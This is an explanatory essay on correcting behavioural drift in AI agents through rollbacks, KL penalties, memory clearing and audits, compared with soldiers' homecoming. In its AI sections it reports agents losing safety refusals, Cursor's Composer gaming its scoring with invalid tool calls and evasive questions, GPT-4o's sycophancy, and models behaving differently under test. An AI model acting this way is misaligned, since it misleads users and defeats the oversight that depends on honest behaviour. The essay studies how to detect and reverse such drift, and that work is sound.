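# Checkpoint Resets, Reference-Model Anchoring and Periodic Audits as Counterparts to Soldiers' Reintegration

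## Where a deployed AI system keeps what it learns

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, uses software tools and acts over many steps with little supervision. Some agents change with use. They get better at their work, but they can also pick up habits their operators don't want. Developers can respond by restoring an earlier copy of the model, keeping it close to a trusted version during training, wiping its notes, or testing it again and acting on the result.

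Suppose an armed force uses AI agents instead of soldiers to sort surveillance reports, plan supply convoys and draft orders for a commander to approve. After a few months the agents are better at spotting unreliable reports and roads that flood. They may also have stopped flagging doubtful identifications, because flagged reports kept coming back for rework. Soldiers with a habit like that eventually go home, where civilian life, debriefing and screening may correct it. The agents have no such return, so someone has to decide what to undo, and that decision depends on where their experience is stored.

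### Weights, context, memory and tools

A language model in use is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability in each situation. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes an agent's next action as depending on the model's weights, a standing instruction, what the agent has just observed, and whatever it has retrieved from memory. A change in any of these can change the agent's behaviour, so each can hold drift, meaning an unchosen change in behaviour since the last vetted state.

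**Weights** are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Training changes them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment.

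*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates drift in the weights with an agent that was tested before and after it trained itself to operate a computer. The training used increasingly difficult practice tasks based on the agent's recent failures. Before training, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites.

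The **context** is the text a model is currently working from, including its instructions, the session history and any notes it has retrieved. It lasts only as long as the session, but a long session can outgrow the space available. Software then replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", the agent may stop asking, even though its weights haven't changed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in context and dropped behavioural constraints without warning.

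**Persistent memory.** Many agents also keep notes or records outside the weights and feed them back into later sessions. Luo and colleagues distinguish the whole store from the part that an agent retrieves for a given task. A bad note can therefore sit unread for weeks and affect behaviour only when a matching case turns up. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent whose records link refunds with good ratings begins to offer refunds to customers who have not asked for one.

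**Tools and workflows.** Agents can write small programs and save them for reuse, and operators can let optimisation software rearrange the steps of an agent's work. In one of Shao and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote a tool to strip personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. It later used the same tool, unchanged, on medical data. This left in ages and postal codes, which an outsider can use to identify the patients. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job and then faced a riskier one. In these tests, eight leading models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, sometimes because the tool was faulty and sometimes because the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

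Drift in a workflow can be harder to see. Shao and colleagues used an optimiser to improve the way an agent wrote code. It produced a sensible-looking workflow in which the agent made three independent attempts, then merged them or picked the best. But the last step favoured more detailed answers, which were more dangerous when the request was for malicious code. The refusal rate for such requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The underlying model did not change, so testing it alone would not have revealed the drift.

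### Drift and wanted learning

A change counts as drift only relative to a starting point. A vetted checkpoint is one that has passed a stated set of behavioural tests and that its developer keeps unchanged. For an agent with memory and tools, the vetted state must also include those so that later versions of them can be compared with it.

The same stores also hold the learning that operators want. Tablan and colleagues gave agents a hard set of 97 banking tasks, in which a simulated customer makes a request and the agent must find the relevant rules among roughly 700 policy documents. The model's weights stayed fixed, but after each attempt the agent could write one rule to an external memory and look it up next time. When told only whether it had passed or failed, an agent running on Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same agent without memory. When it also received the correct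 sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. Wiping such a store to remove one bad rule would erase these gains too. A corrective should therefore be judged as much by retention, the share of the skill gained during deployment that remains afterward, as by the drift it removes.

Drift also isn't always harmful. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small models on mathematics and programming, and scored their skill at those tasks separately from 15 aspects of conduct, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and acceptance of correction. After supervised fine-tuning, about as many conduct scores had improved as had worsened. The training wasn't aimed at either change, so both count as drift. An operator may well want to keep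 the improvements, but somebody has to look at them before deciding.

### How systems in use learn after release

Most agents in use run on weights that the developer fixes at release and replaces only with an occasional new version. According to Tablan and colleagues, this is usually because retraining needs costly infrastructure and can overwrite skills the model already had (catastrophic forgetting), and because every update requires a new cycle of evaluation and safety testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the loss of certification as the main obstacle. Between release and retirement, a model collects a benchmark report, a review by testers who try to make it fail, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. Once the weights change, these documents no longer describe the model in use, so an armed force that had approved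 the system for operations would have to approve it again.

The clearest exception in 2026 is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into scores, and uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and ships it if nothing has got significantly worse. In a trial on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

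The cycle also taught Composer two unwanted habits. The first was making invalid tool calls. Cursor at first discarded every example that contained one, so Composer avoided a bad score when it made an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. Training reinforced these calls until Cursor began to count them as failures. The second habit was asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. This was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and any one of the questions might have looked reasonable. But the scoring never penalised Composer for code it had not written, so training favoured these questions too, and the share of responses with an edit began to fall. Cursor's staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the scoring.

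Other companies now sell this kind of training as a service. Inc. Russia reported in autumn 2026 on one of them, a startup called Trajectory. Customers connect an openly available model to their own work applications and gather data on how well it performs, and the platform then retrains it automatically. Trajectory's clients include the legal AI company Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia. The founders say that people keep control of the training and that unsupervised self-improvement is dangerous.

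The large laboratories' own products mostly keep what they learn in memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service that lets agents save what they learn as ordinary files. Several agents can share one store, and a customer can make an organisation-wide store read-only while keeping individual users' stores writable. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version of a memory or redact it. Anthropic reports that the online retailer Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97% with agents that use this memory.

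In May 2026 Anthropic added a process it calls dreaming. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that dreaming runs on a schedule, looks through past sessions for patterns and rewrites the memory, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the changes. The patterns include recurring mistakes, shared preferences and workflows that agents converge on. Some of those workflows could be harmful. For example, if twenty agents have all dropped the same tedious check, a shared memory could lead another agent to drop it too. The option of human review matters most in cases like this, though a reviewer would still need to notice that the check is missing.

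ChatGPT has a background process of the same name. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it draws on many conversations to build a memory of each user and revises that memory over time, so that a note about a coming trip becomes a note about a past one. Users can read and correct a summary, but the summary is not the only record. OpenAI warned in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, when the feature was new in 2024, that deleting a chat does not erase the memories drawn from it. Its help pages explain that past chats also remain after a user deletes the remembered information.

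Experience can also move from memory into weights. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user has left the relevant setting on; by default it does not train on content from business and education customers. This process is slow, and lessons from one year's conversations may appear in a later model, mixed with everything else in its training. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a research paper from March 2026, describes a shorter loop in which developers extract lessons from a model's use, train them into its weights, release the updated model to collect more experience, and repeat.

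A model can go further and edit its own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights did this and raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way. It remains a laboratory result, and no deployed product uses the method.

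### Matching the corrective to the store

A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier checkpoint, ideally a vetted one, and it acts on the weights alone.

A KL penalty also acts on the weights, but it does so during training, before drift has built up. The developer chooses a reference policy, usually the model as it stood when the training run began, and compares the probabilities that it and the model in training give to the same responses. The KL divergence measures how far apart those probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Training subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the model's task score, so a departure from the reference is worthwhile only if it raises the task score by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger multiplier, written β, keeps the model closer to the reference.

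Clearing removes the current context, the persistent memory or both, and leaves the weights as they are.

A periodic audit runs the system through held-out behavioural tests, which nobody used in training or in choosing between models. An audit does not itself change anything the system has stored, so it is useful only if a bad result triggers one of the other correctives or leads someone to take the system out of service.

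A fix applied to the wrong store can leave the problem in place. Wiping Composer's context would not have stopped the broken tool calls, because that habit was in the weights. A rollback does not remove a bad note from memory, and notes can outlast the model that wrote them. Tablan and colleagues had Mistral Large read the memory built up by Claude Sonnet 5, and vice versa. Each model did better with the other's notes than with none, by about 22 percentage points for Mistral Large and 7 for Sonnet 5. Those notes held verified solutions, but a harmful shortcut written in the same plain language could presumably transfer just as easily. An armed force that replaced the model but kept the old memory might therefore get the old habits back.

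A rollback in the strict sense replaces only the model, and clearing memory may leave an agent's tools (its saved programs) and workflow (the order in which it works) unchanged. Operators therefore have to keep vetted versions of the tools and workflow and restore them separately. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for weaknesses before adding it to the collection, then having a second model check it again whenever an agent reuses it in a new setting, though they did not test the idea. Audits can also cover tools and workflows if they run on the whole agent, with its memory, tools and workflow in place.

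## What homecoming does for soldiers, and how far the comparison goes

Going home changes several things for soldiers at once, whereas an agent's operator may have to correct each store separately. Soldiers leave the place where their habits made sense, live among people who never shared those habits, talk the tour over with comrades and answer questions about their health. They also keep what they learned. Armies have studied parts of this process for decades, but mainly to find out whether it protects soldiers' mental health, and they know much less about whether it corrects conduct.

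### Janowitz on soldiers and civilian society

Morris Janowitz, often considered the founder of American military sociology, argued for keeping soldiers close to civilians. In his book *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he proposed that armies become constabulary forces. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Janowitz Citizen* quotes his definition of such a force as one that is always prepared to act, is "committed to the minimum use of force" and seeks workable international relations instead of victory. An essay on the book, *The Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking*, explains that Janowitz wanted armies to drop the sharp division between peacetime and wartime and stay ready all the time, but did not want soldiers to become police.

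Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Mission* (1960), an extract from Janowitz's work, describes how military establishments used to expand rapidly for a war and shrink just as rapidly afterwards. Most soldiers then went back to civilian jobs. A permanently ready force sends fewer people home, so it has to maintain its ties to society while its members are still serving. An AI system that runs all year is in much the same position.

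According to panel remarks from The Trebuchet, Samuel Huntington, a political scientist of the same period, favoured a politically neutral military with autonomy over its own expertise and some cultural isolation from the rest of society. Janowitz, by contrast, favoured integration. Applied to AI, Huntington's approach would rely mostly on standards that developers train into a model before release, while Janowitz's would keep checking the model against something outside the deployment.

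Janowitz (1959) gave his reasons in an earlier work, *Sociology and the Military Establishment*. It discusses primary groups, which are small circles, such as a squad or an aircrew, whose members deal with each other face to face. These groups impose standards of behaviour on their members, but Janowitz thought the standards were "hardly self-generated" and came from the wider military and civilian society. He thought civilian rules affected soldiers even in combat. Some American soldiers broke down from guilt or anxiety about killing, which he attributed to the taboos they had grown up with.

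That influence weakens with distance. In the Korean War, Janowitz wrote, civilian society reached combat troops' daily lives only through their families. When communication failed under the stress of battle, soldiers began to feel that higher authority was acting arbitrarily. He warned that a highly cohesive group can still obstruct the goals of the organisation it belongs to. These observations suggest how a unit's norms could drift on deployment and why going home might help. But Janowitz wrote mostly about how armies organise themselves and develop their officers, and he didn't test whether returning home restores anyone's norms.

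He also distinguished two kinds of militarism. In "designed militarism", military leaders set out to change or destroy civilian institutions. "Unanticipated militarism" develops when a country lacks effective ways of controlling its forces and its civilian leaders fail to act consistently. This second kind closely resembles drift in an AI system, because nobody has to plan either one.

Civilian society can only correct what it knows about, and Janowitz doubted that it knew enough about the military. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quotes his complaint that even the politically alert public "prefers to remain uninformed" on the subject. The Australian Army Research Centre similarly observes that Australia's soldiers have mostly fought far away, out of sight of the citizens they represent. It adds that the country's professional soldiers have arguably grown further from society since the Vietnam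 War.

### A norm that survived repeated homecomings

In November 2020 Australia published the findings of a four-year inquiry into its special forces in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, the judge and army reserve general who led it, reported credible information that 25 current or former members had unlawfully killed 39 people or helped to do so. The inquiry's findings were not criminal convictions. Brereton described patrol commanders who made junior soldiers shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice called blooding. Soldiers also planted weapons or radios beside bodies. Brereton thought this had probably begun as a small deception to avoid questions when someone shot in a lawful engagement turned out to be unarmed. Later, soldiers used it to hide deliberate killings.

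The soldiers did go home between tours. *Deployment-related mental health support* (Vermetten, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared five armies in Afghanistan, using documents and interviews from 2010. Australian special forces usually served about four months in a calendar year, whereas US Army tours typically lasted twelve. Australia's standard procedure included a group debriefing, a psychological screening and an interview before personnel left the country of deployment, and another screening and interview about three months later. Yet Brereton placed most of the killings in 2012 and 2013, after years of rotations.

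Frequent trips home with screening were therefore not enough. One likely reason is that the screening checked for distress and trouble adjusting, and a soldier who has come to regard an unlawful killing as normal may show neither. Another likely reason is that the practices were kept secret, so families and neighbours could hardly object to them, and soldiers then went back to work with colleagues who knew and had kept quiet.

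### The separate jobs of a return home

**Removal from the setting** takes away the pressures that produced a habit. Castro (2014), in *The US framework for understanding, preventing, and caring for the mental health*, reviews surveys that US military teams have carried out in combat zones since 2003. Longer and repeated deployments increased depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) when soldiers had too little time to recover between them. The surveys also linked frequent combat and mental health problems to mistreatment of non-combatants. This link is some of the most direct evidence that deployment conditions affect conduct, but it is only a correlation, and soldiers who see more combat may also have more occasions to mistreat them.

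Removing people completely from a harmful setting can have drawbacks. Early in the Second World War, according to Janowitz, American medical services quickly sent psychiatric casualties to hospitals in the rear, and very few returned to combat duty. Psychiatrists later moved treatment closer to the front, where they could draw on a soldier's wish not to abandon his comrades, and more men went back. Vermetten and colleagues cite later studies in which soldiers treated in forward units had lower rates of PTSD than similarly traumatised soldiers treated in the rear. A harmful setting can contain relationships that help people recover, so the best remedy may leave part of it in place.

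**Renewed contact with outside norms** happens largely without the army's involvement. A returning soldier deals with relatives, friends and perhaps a civilian employer, none of whom has to accept the unit's view of what is normal. Janowitz's work on senior officers offers some indirect support for the value of such contact. *The Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking* recounts his finding that officers who adapted quickly had often taken unusual posts, such as secondments, university teaching or international roles, and credits these posts with teaching them to question their own assumptions. But flexible officers may also have been more likely to seek such posts.

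**Guided reflection** gives soldiers a chance to make sense of a tour. Many armies offer it during third-location decompression, a short stop between the war and home. In 2010 British troops spent 36 hours at such a stop, including an hour of mental health briefings. Canadians spent three days in Cyprus, and Dutch soldiers spent two or three days on Crete, with leisure activities and a group discussion. The US Army instead ran a two-week programme at its home bases before soldiers went on leave.

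Some forms of reflection don't help. All five armies that Vermetten and colleagues studied had abandoned the single-session psychological debriefing that once followed traumatic incidents. Research outside the military had found that it could harm people's mental health, especially among those in most distress. Commanders now lead reviews of what happened, while chaplains and mental health staff watch for people who don't recover on their own.

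**Screening** is meant to catch problems that the other steps have missed. Canada used a questionnaire and an in-depth interview three to six months after return. The Netherlands held an interview at three months and sent a questionnaire at six. Britain did no formal screening, though soldiers received another briefing or talk after 12 weeks. Screening depends on candour, and soldiers with problems may have the strongest reasons to hide them. In one large US study that Castro describes, soldiers who screened positive for a mental health problem reported two to three times as much stigma about such problems as those who didn't.

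**Skill and memory** survive homecoming. After decompression, a soldier can still read a road for signs of an ambush and remember what went wrong on the tour. Battlemind, a US Army training programme for returning soldiers, builds on this. It treats many problems at home as ways of coping that don't fit the new situation, and teaches soldiers to adapt them without trying to make them forget the deployment.

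### Rotating soldiers and rotating units

Armies can replace soldiers one at a time or bring whole units home together, and the choice affects which norms survive. The United States long replaced soldiers individually. Janowitz thought this partly reflected a political instinct, as if breaking up units with their own military traditions "would guarantee civilian supremacy". A unit whose members keep leaving has trouble keeping any tradition. But a lone newcomer to a settled squad is more likely to adopt its norms than to change them, so slow individual rotation can also preserve bad habits.

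Breaking up groups makes them less effective. Janowitz cites a study of about 70 small actions during the airborne landings in Normandy in 1944. Few succeeded if the drop had scattered the original unit, and leaders who gathered men they had never commanded almost always got poor results. Captain Roger Little, who observed an infantry company in Korea over the winter of 1952–53, found that the main bond had shrunk to pairs of "buddies" because the squad was spread out and its members rotated quickly. The Army later changed its rules to let four friends transfer together.

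Cohesion can also protect good norms. Janowitz reports that most of the American prisoners who collaborated with their captors in Korea seem to have come from units that had never become cohesive. These prisoners had also suffered severe mistreatment, so poor cohesion may not be the whole explanation. Still, an army that breaks up every close-knit group to get rid of bad habits may also lose groups whose members would have held each other to good ones.

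By the time of the war in Afghanistan, armies combined the two methods. Vermetten and colleagues found that units usually trained together for months before deploying, while individual soldiers in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States moved to new posts every two to three years. Australian regular units often stayed together through several operations, but Australian special forces teams typically met about three months before a tour and split up afterwards. This should have made it harder for one team to pass on its habits, but rotation can only dilute a norm if the replacements come from somewhere that doesn't share it. Each new team drew on the same small pool of soldiers, which is presumably why the practices that Brereton described persisted.

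This problem is harder to solve with AI agents. Suppose several agents sort surveillance reports together and have stopped flagging doubtful identifications. Replacing one of them resembles individual rotation, and the new agent may pick up the habit from the team's shared notes. Replacing all the agents and their notes resembles unit rotation, but the team also loses what it had learned about unreliable sources. If the habit is in the weights and every agent is a copy of the same model, neither method works, because each replacement already has the habit.

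### Evidence on decompression and Battlemind

Researchers have tested several short programmes for returning soldiers. Karolaakso, Mikkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Returning home from a full-scale armed conflict*, reviewed 42 studies and reports to find support that an army could give within three days, even to tens of thousands of people. The strongest evidence concerns a programme called Battlemind. Its sessions typically last 40 to 60 minutes, teach coping skills such as managing anger and resolving conflicts, and use videos of soldiers going through the same transition. Battlemind debriefing adds a guided group discussion, which keeps the retelling of traumatic events short so that participants don't relive them or distress others.

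The first large trial, by Adler and other researchers, began with 2,297 US soldiers who had just spent a year in Iraq. The researchers randomly assigned whole platoons to Battlemind debriefing, small-group Battlemind training, large-group Battlemind training, or ordinary stress education. Four months later they had follow-up results for 1,060 soldiers, fewer than half. Among soldiers with the most combat exposure, all three forms of Battlemind reduced PTSD symptoms more than stress education did.

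The effects were small. *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals* (Eșanu, van Ee and colleagues, 2026) reports them as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For PTSD symptoms in the high-exposure group, d was 0.21 for debriefing, 0.14 for small-group training and 0.16 for large-group training. Large-group training also reduced depression at every level of combat exposure, with a d of 0.30. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average trained soldier did better than about 62% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the training had no effect.

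Later results were mixed. Castro and other researchers gave an hour of Battlemind training to soldiers four months after they returned from Iraq, in a trial with 1,645 participants. Six months later, the trained soldiers had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression and were more satisfied with their lives, regardless of how much combat they had seen. The training also initially reduced stigma about seeking help, but that benefit had disappeared by the follow-up. Thomas and other researchers then tested small-group and large-group training on 2,439 soldiers. After three months, they found no effect on PTSD or depression compared with other stress training, but soldiers in the small groups rated the sessions more highly and felt more supported by the army.

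Karolaakso and colleagues put Battlemind's effects below 0.30 for soldiers with high combat exposure and below 0.15 for those with low exposure. The low-exposure figure conflicts with Eșanu and colleagues, who report an effect on depression that reached 0.30 regardless of exposure. The benefit is modest either way, but it may still be worthwhile for an army, because an hour-long class costs little and can reach hundreds of soldiers at once.

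The evidence for decompression is weaker. A British study of 3,071 troops compared those who had stopped at a third location with those who went straight home. The researchers did not assign people at random, so they used statistical methods to make the groups more comparable. The two groups found the transition equally easy. Among soldiers with less combat exposure, those who had decompressed reported fewer PTSD symptoms, physical complaints and alcohol problems. Soldiers with high exposure showed no such benefit, possibly because severe symptoms kept them from making use of the break. In a survey of 11,304 British personnel, about 80% had been reluctant to take part in decompression, but 91% found it useful afterwards.

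In another study, of 3,143 people, those who had been through decompression reported fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression for six months, but their medical records showed no such difference. The researchers suggested that decompression might have encouraged more people to seek treatment and so led to more diagnoses. A check that counts recorded problems can make a useful programme look ineffective if the programme also makes people more willing to report them.

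The main outcomes in the Battlemind and decompression studies were symptoms, sleep, drinking, satisfaction, stigma and perceived support. None of these shows whether soldiers had returned to their army's rules on the use of force. An earlier US trial of group debriefing with 952 soldiers came closer because it measured aggression. Eșanu and colleagues report a small benefit (d = 0.10) eight or nine months later for soldiers highly exposed to traumatic events, compared with those who only completed surveys. The debriefed group also scored slightly higher for alcohol problems. A general aggression score would still not show whether a soldier had abused a prisoner or lied in a report.

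PTSD scores also can't substitute for a measure of conduct. Castro describes a joint study of British and American troops in which PTSD rates were almost the same, at 3.9% and 3.6%, after adjusting for age, marital status and combat experience. Aggression was more than twice as common among the British, at 17.3% against 7.7%. The trials offer some evidence that a structured return can ease distress, but they don't show that it corrects bad norms. Homecoming therefore doesn't prove that a similar corrective will work on an AI system.

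### Matching homecoming to AI correctives

The comparison is still useful for seeing which jobs someone has to do when an AI system has no home to return to.

| What homecoming does | Nearest AI corrective | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Takes soldiers away from the setting | Clearing context, persistent memory or both | Habits in the weights remain |
| Puts soldiers among people with other norms | A KL penalty during training, or a rollback afterwards | The standard is a fixed model that someone has selected |
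| Helps soldiers reflect on the tour | Reviewing memory and removing harmful lessons | A reviewer or program decides what to keep |
| Screens soldiers for problems | Held-out behavioural tests | A bad result corrects nothing by itself |
| Leaves skill and memory intact | None | Rollback and full clearing delete useful learning too |

The most practical difference is that a rollback erases useful learning along with the harmful. Suppose that, during a deployment, retraining taught the army's planning agents which roads flood but also taught them to stop flagging doubtful identifications. Restoring the checkpoint from before the deployment would remove both lessons. Knowledge of the roads kept in a separate memory would survive, but the operator would still have to sort useful notes from harmful ones.

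A rollback also removes any trace in the weights of what went wrong, so the restored model goes back to work as it was before the mistake. If flagged reports still come back for rework, further training may again teach it to stop flagging them. Cursor dealt with its coding model's unwanted habits by changing the scoring that had rewarded them, and an armed force would similarly need to fix the work itself. Homecoming has the same weakness when soldiers return to an unchanged deployment, but a soldier who remembers a mistake can recognise the same pressure on the next tour and perhaps warn others about it.

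In other respects a model is easier to correct than a person. None of the five armies Vermetten and colleagues compared formally screened soldiers' mental health immediately before deployment, because research had found little evidence that screening could predict who would have problems. Karolaakso and colleagues note that many studies of returning soldiers also lack baseline measurements or a proper control group. A developer who has kept a vetted checkpoint can run the same tests on it and the current model. The developer can also correct one copy, leave another as it was, and compare them on the same tasks, which nobody can do with a soldier.

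An army usually has to infer a returning soldier's state from questionnaires and interviews, but a developer can also observe a model's conduct directly, by putting it in a simulated operation and checking whether it flags a doubtful identification. This helps only if the model behaves in the test as it does at work. Soldiers may hide symptoms to protect their careers, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is probably being tested.

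### Who controls the standard

An army doesn't choose the society its soldiers return to. Relatives, courts, journalists and voters can disagree with commanders and with one another. Their influence may be weak, as the Australian case shows, but commanders can't replace them with people who approve of what the unit has done.

A vetted checkpoint offers no such independence by itself. The company or armed force that deploys a model may also write its tests and decide which version passes. If commanders like the faster reports they get from agents that no longer flag doubtful identifications, they could approve the current model as the new standard. Any later rollback would then restore the habit it was meant to remove. A KL penalty would also pull the model toward that habit if they made the same version the reference policy.

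An armed force could reduce this risk by giving an outside body custody of the checkpoint and the tests, and the power to refuse a replacement. This would come closer to the civilian control that Janowitz wanted. He expected new military technology to make armies rely more on civilian technicians, and AI developers partly fit that description. But a few engineers at a supplier are a much narrower link to society than the families and communities of thousands of soldiers, and their income may depend on the military.

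Unlike a checkpoint, society also changes, and the racial integration of the US armed forces shows why this can matter. Janowitz describes how earlier policies kept Black soldiers in segregated units and prevented the military from using their abilities well. During the Korean War, pressure from civilian leaders and the demands of battle broke this system down, while residential segregation was still widespread in civilian America. Resetting the army to its 1940 state would have restored segregation as the vetted norm. Some of what a force learns on deployment may be better than both the standard it left with and the norms of the society it comes home to.

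A fixed checkpoint therefore still needs review, because laws, military rules and public expectations may change. But if it is updated too readily, each update can make recent drift part of the standard. Whoever controls the checkpoint has to decide which changes to accept, and should be able to explain that decision to people outside the deployment.

These decisions matter more when many agents share a checkpoint. Soldiers return to many different homes, so one family's bad influence doesn't reach the whole army, but a developer may restore thousands of agents from a single checkpoint. If the vetting missed a fault, every restored copy will have it, and comparing the copies won't reveal it. A repair to that checkpoint can also reach every copy, which no homecoming programme could do for an army.

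## Rolling back to a vetted checkpoint

An operator can roll a model back simply by loading an earlier file of weights. The harder tasks are having a trustworthy copy ready, noticing that the current model has drifted, and deciding how far back to go.

### From saving to re-testing

Suppose the armed force retrains its report-sorting agents every week on their own work. Before the first deployment, it saves a copy of the weights and tests the copy's behaviour, including whether it flags doubtful identifications. If the copy passes, it becomes the vetted checkpoint. The force stores it where the agents and their operators can't overwrite it, and records a digital fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone altered even one weight. It also saves a checkpoint after each week's retraining.

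Next, somebody has to notice the drift, perhaps through a routine test, a complaint or an odd trend in the agents' work. The force then chooses a checkpoint, loads it in place of the current model and runs the tests again before the agents go back to work. The old weights need retesting even though they passed before, because they will now run with newer notes, tools and instructions, a combination nobody has tested.

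Shao and colleagues include most of these steps in a checklist for agents that modify themselves. They recommend keeping a permanent log of every change, clearly marking safe checkpoints, and testing each new version for safety before it goes live. They also want operators to test the rollback mechanism in advance and write a plan for shutting an agent down, restoring it and investigating what happened. In a rehearsal, operators might find, for example, that the latest software no longer loads the old weights.

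### Finding the last good checkpoint

The original vetted checkpoint is usually the safest choice, but restoring it discards everything the model learned during deployment. A later checkpoint may contain much of that learning and still be free of the drift.

Suppose the force has 16 checkpoints. Number 1 is the vetted one, and the current model, which has had another week of training since number 16, no longer flags doubtful identifications. If drift only grows, every checkpoint up to some point will pass the test and every later one will fail, so the force can halve the range with each test. It starts with checkpoint 9. The last good checkpoint is between 9 and 16 if 9 passes, and between 1 and 8 if it fails. Either way, eight candidates remain, and three more tests narrow them to one, for a total of four. Working backwards one checkpoint at a time could take 15 tests.

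The table shows this search in two cases. In the first, checkpoints 1 to 11 are good and the rest are bad. In the second, behaviour worsens and then recovers for a while, so checkpoints 1 to 6 are good, 7 to 10 are bad, 11 to 14 are good again, and 15 and 16 are bad.

| Test | Drift only grows | Behaviour worsens, then recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 passes, leaving 9–16 | 9 fails, leaving 1–8 |
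| 2 | 13 fails, leaving 9–12 | 5 passes, leaving 5–8 |
| 3 | 11 passes, leaving 11–12 | 7 fails, leaving 5–6 |
| 4 | 12 fails, leaving 11 | 6 passes, leaving 6 |
| True last good checkpoint | 11 | 14 |

In the second case, the first test falls in the bad stretch, so the force discards every later checkpoint without looking at it. The force ends up with a good checkpoint but loses eight more weeks of learning than necessary.

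Both patterns occur in practice. Shao and colleagues tested two models every 10 steps during 200 steps of self-training and found a clear downward trend in safety, which suits the halving method. By contrast, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made a model's conduct worsen and recover by switching between harmful and harmless training data. An operator who changes the data or the scoring partway through a deployment, as Cursor did with its coding model, could accidentally produce a similar pattern.

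Vetting one checkpoint also doesn't show that later ones are safe. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained a model to give bad financial advice while penalising changes in 20 internal features that they had linked to wider misconduct. With a strong penalty, the wider misconduct stayed rare during one pass through the training data. When they continued training on the same data with the penalty still in place, the misconduct gradually came back.

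Searching backwards from the newest checkpoint and stopping at the first pass avoids the problem in the table. In the second case, it would find checkpoint 14 in three tests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) searched this way in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which was practical because each of their training runs had only about eight checkpoints. With hundreds of checkpoints, an operator could first test a spread of them to see whether behaviour ever recovered, and then halve the range around the latest change from pass to fail.

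Test results vary by chance, and a single wrong result can send a binary search into the wrong half, so it makes sense to repeat the test with more cases on the chosen checkpoint and its neighbour. The test covers only one habit, so the checkpoint still has to pass the full set of tests before it counts as vetted. A checkpoint from a period of recovery needs particular care, because later training may have covered up the habit without removing it.

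### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model took place in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a first account published within days, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

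In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

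The update had passed OpenAI's review. It did well on prepared test sets, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results, released the update and later called that decision wrong.

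OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched early use over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 29 April that free users already had the older version and paying users would get it later that day. The full update had therefore been in use for about four days.

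The rollback removed the whole update, including any gains OpenAI had made in using feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI did not quantify those gains in either account. Because it usually tests adjustments separately before combining them, it could in principle reintroduce the useful ones one by one, which is an advantage over an operator whose model learns continuously.

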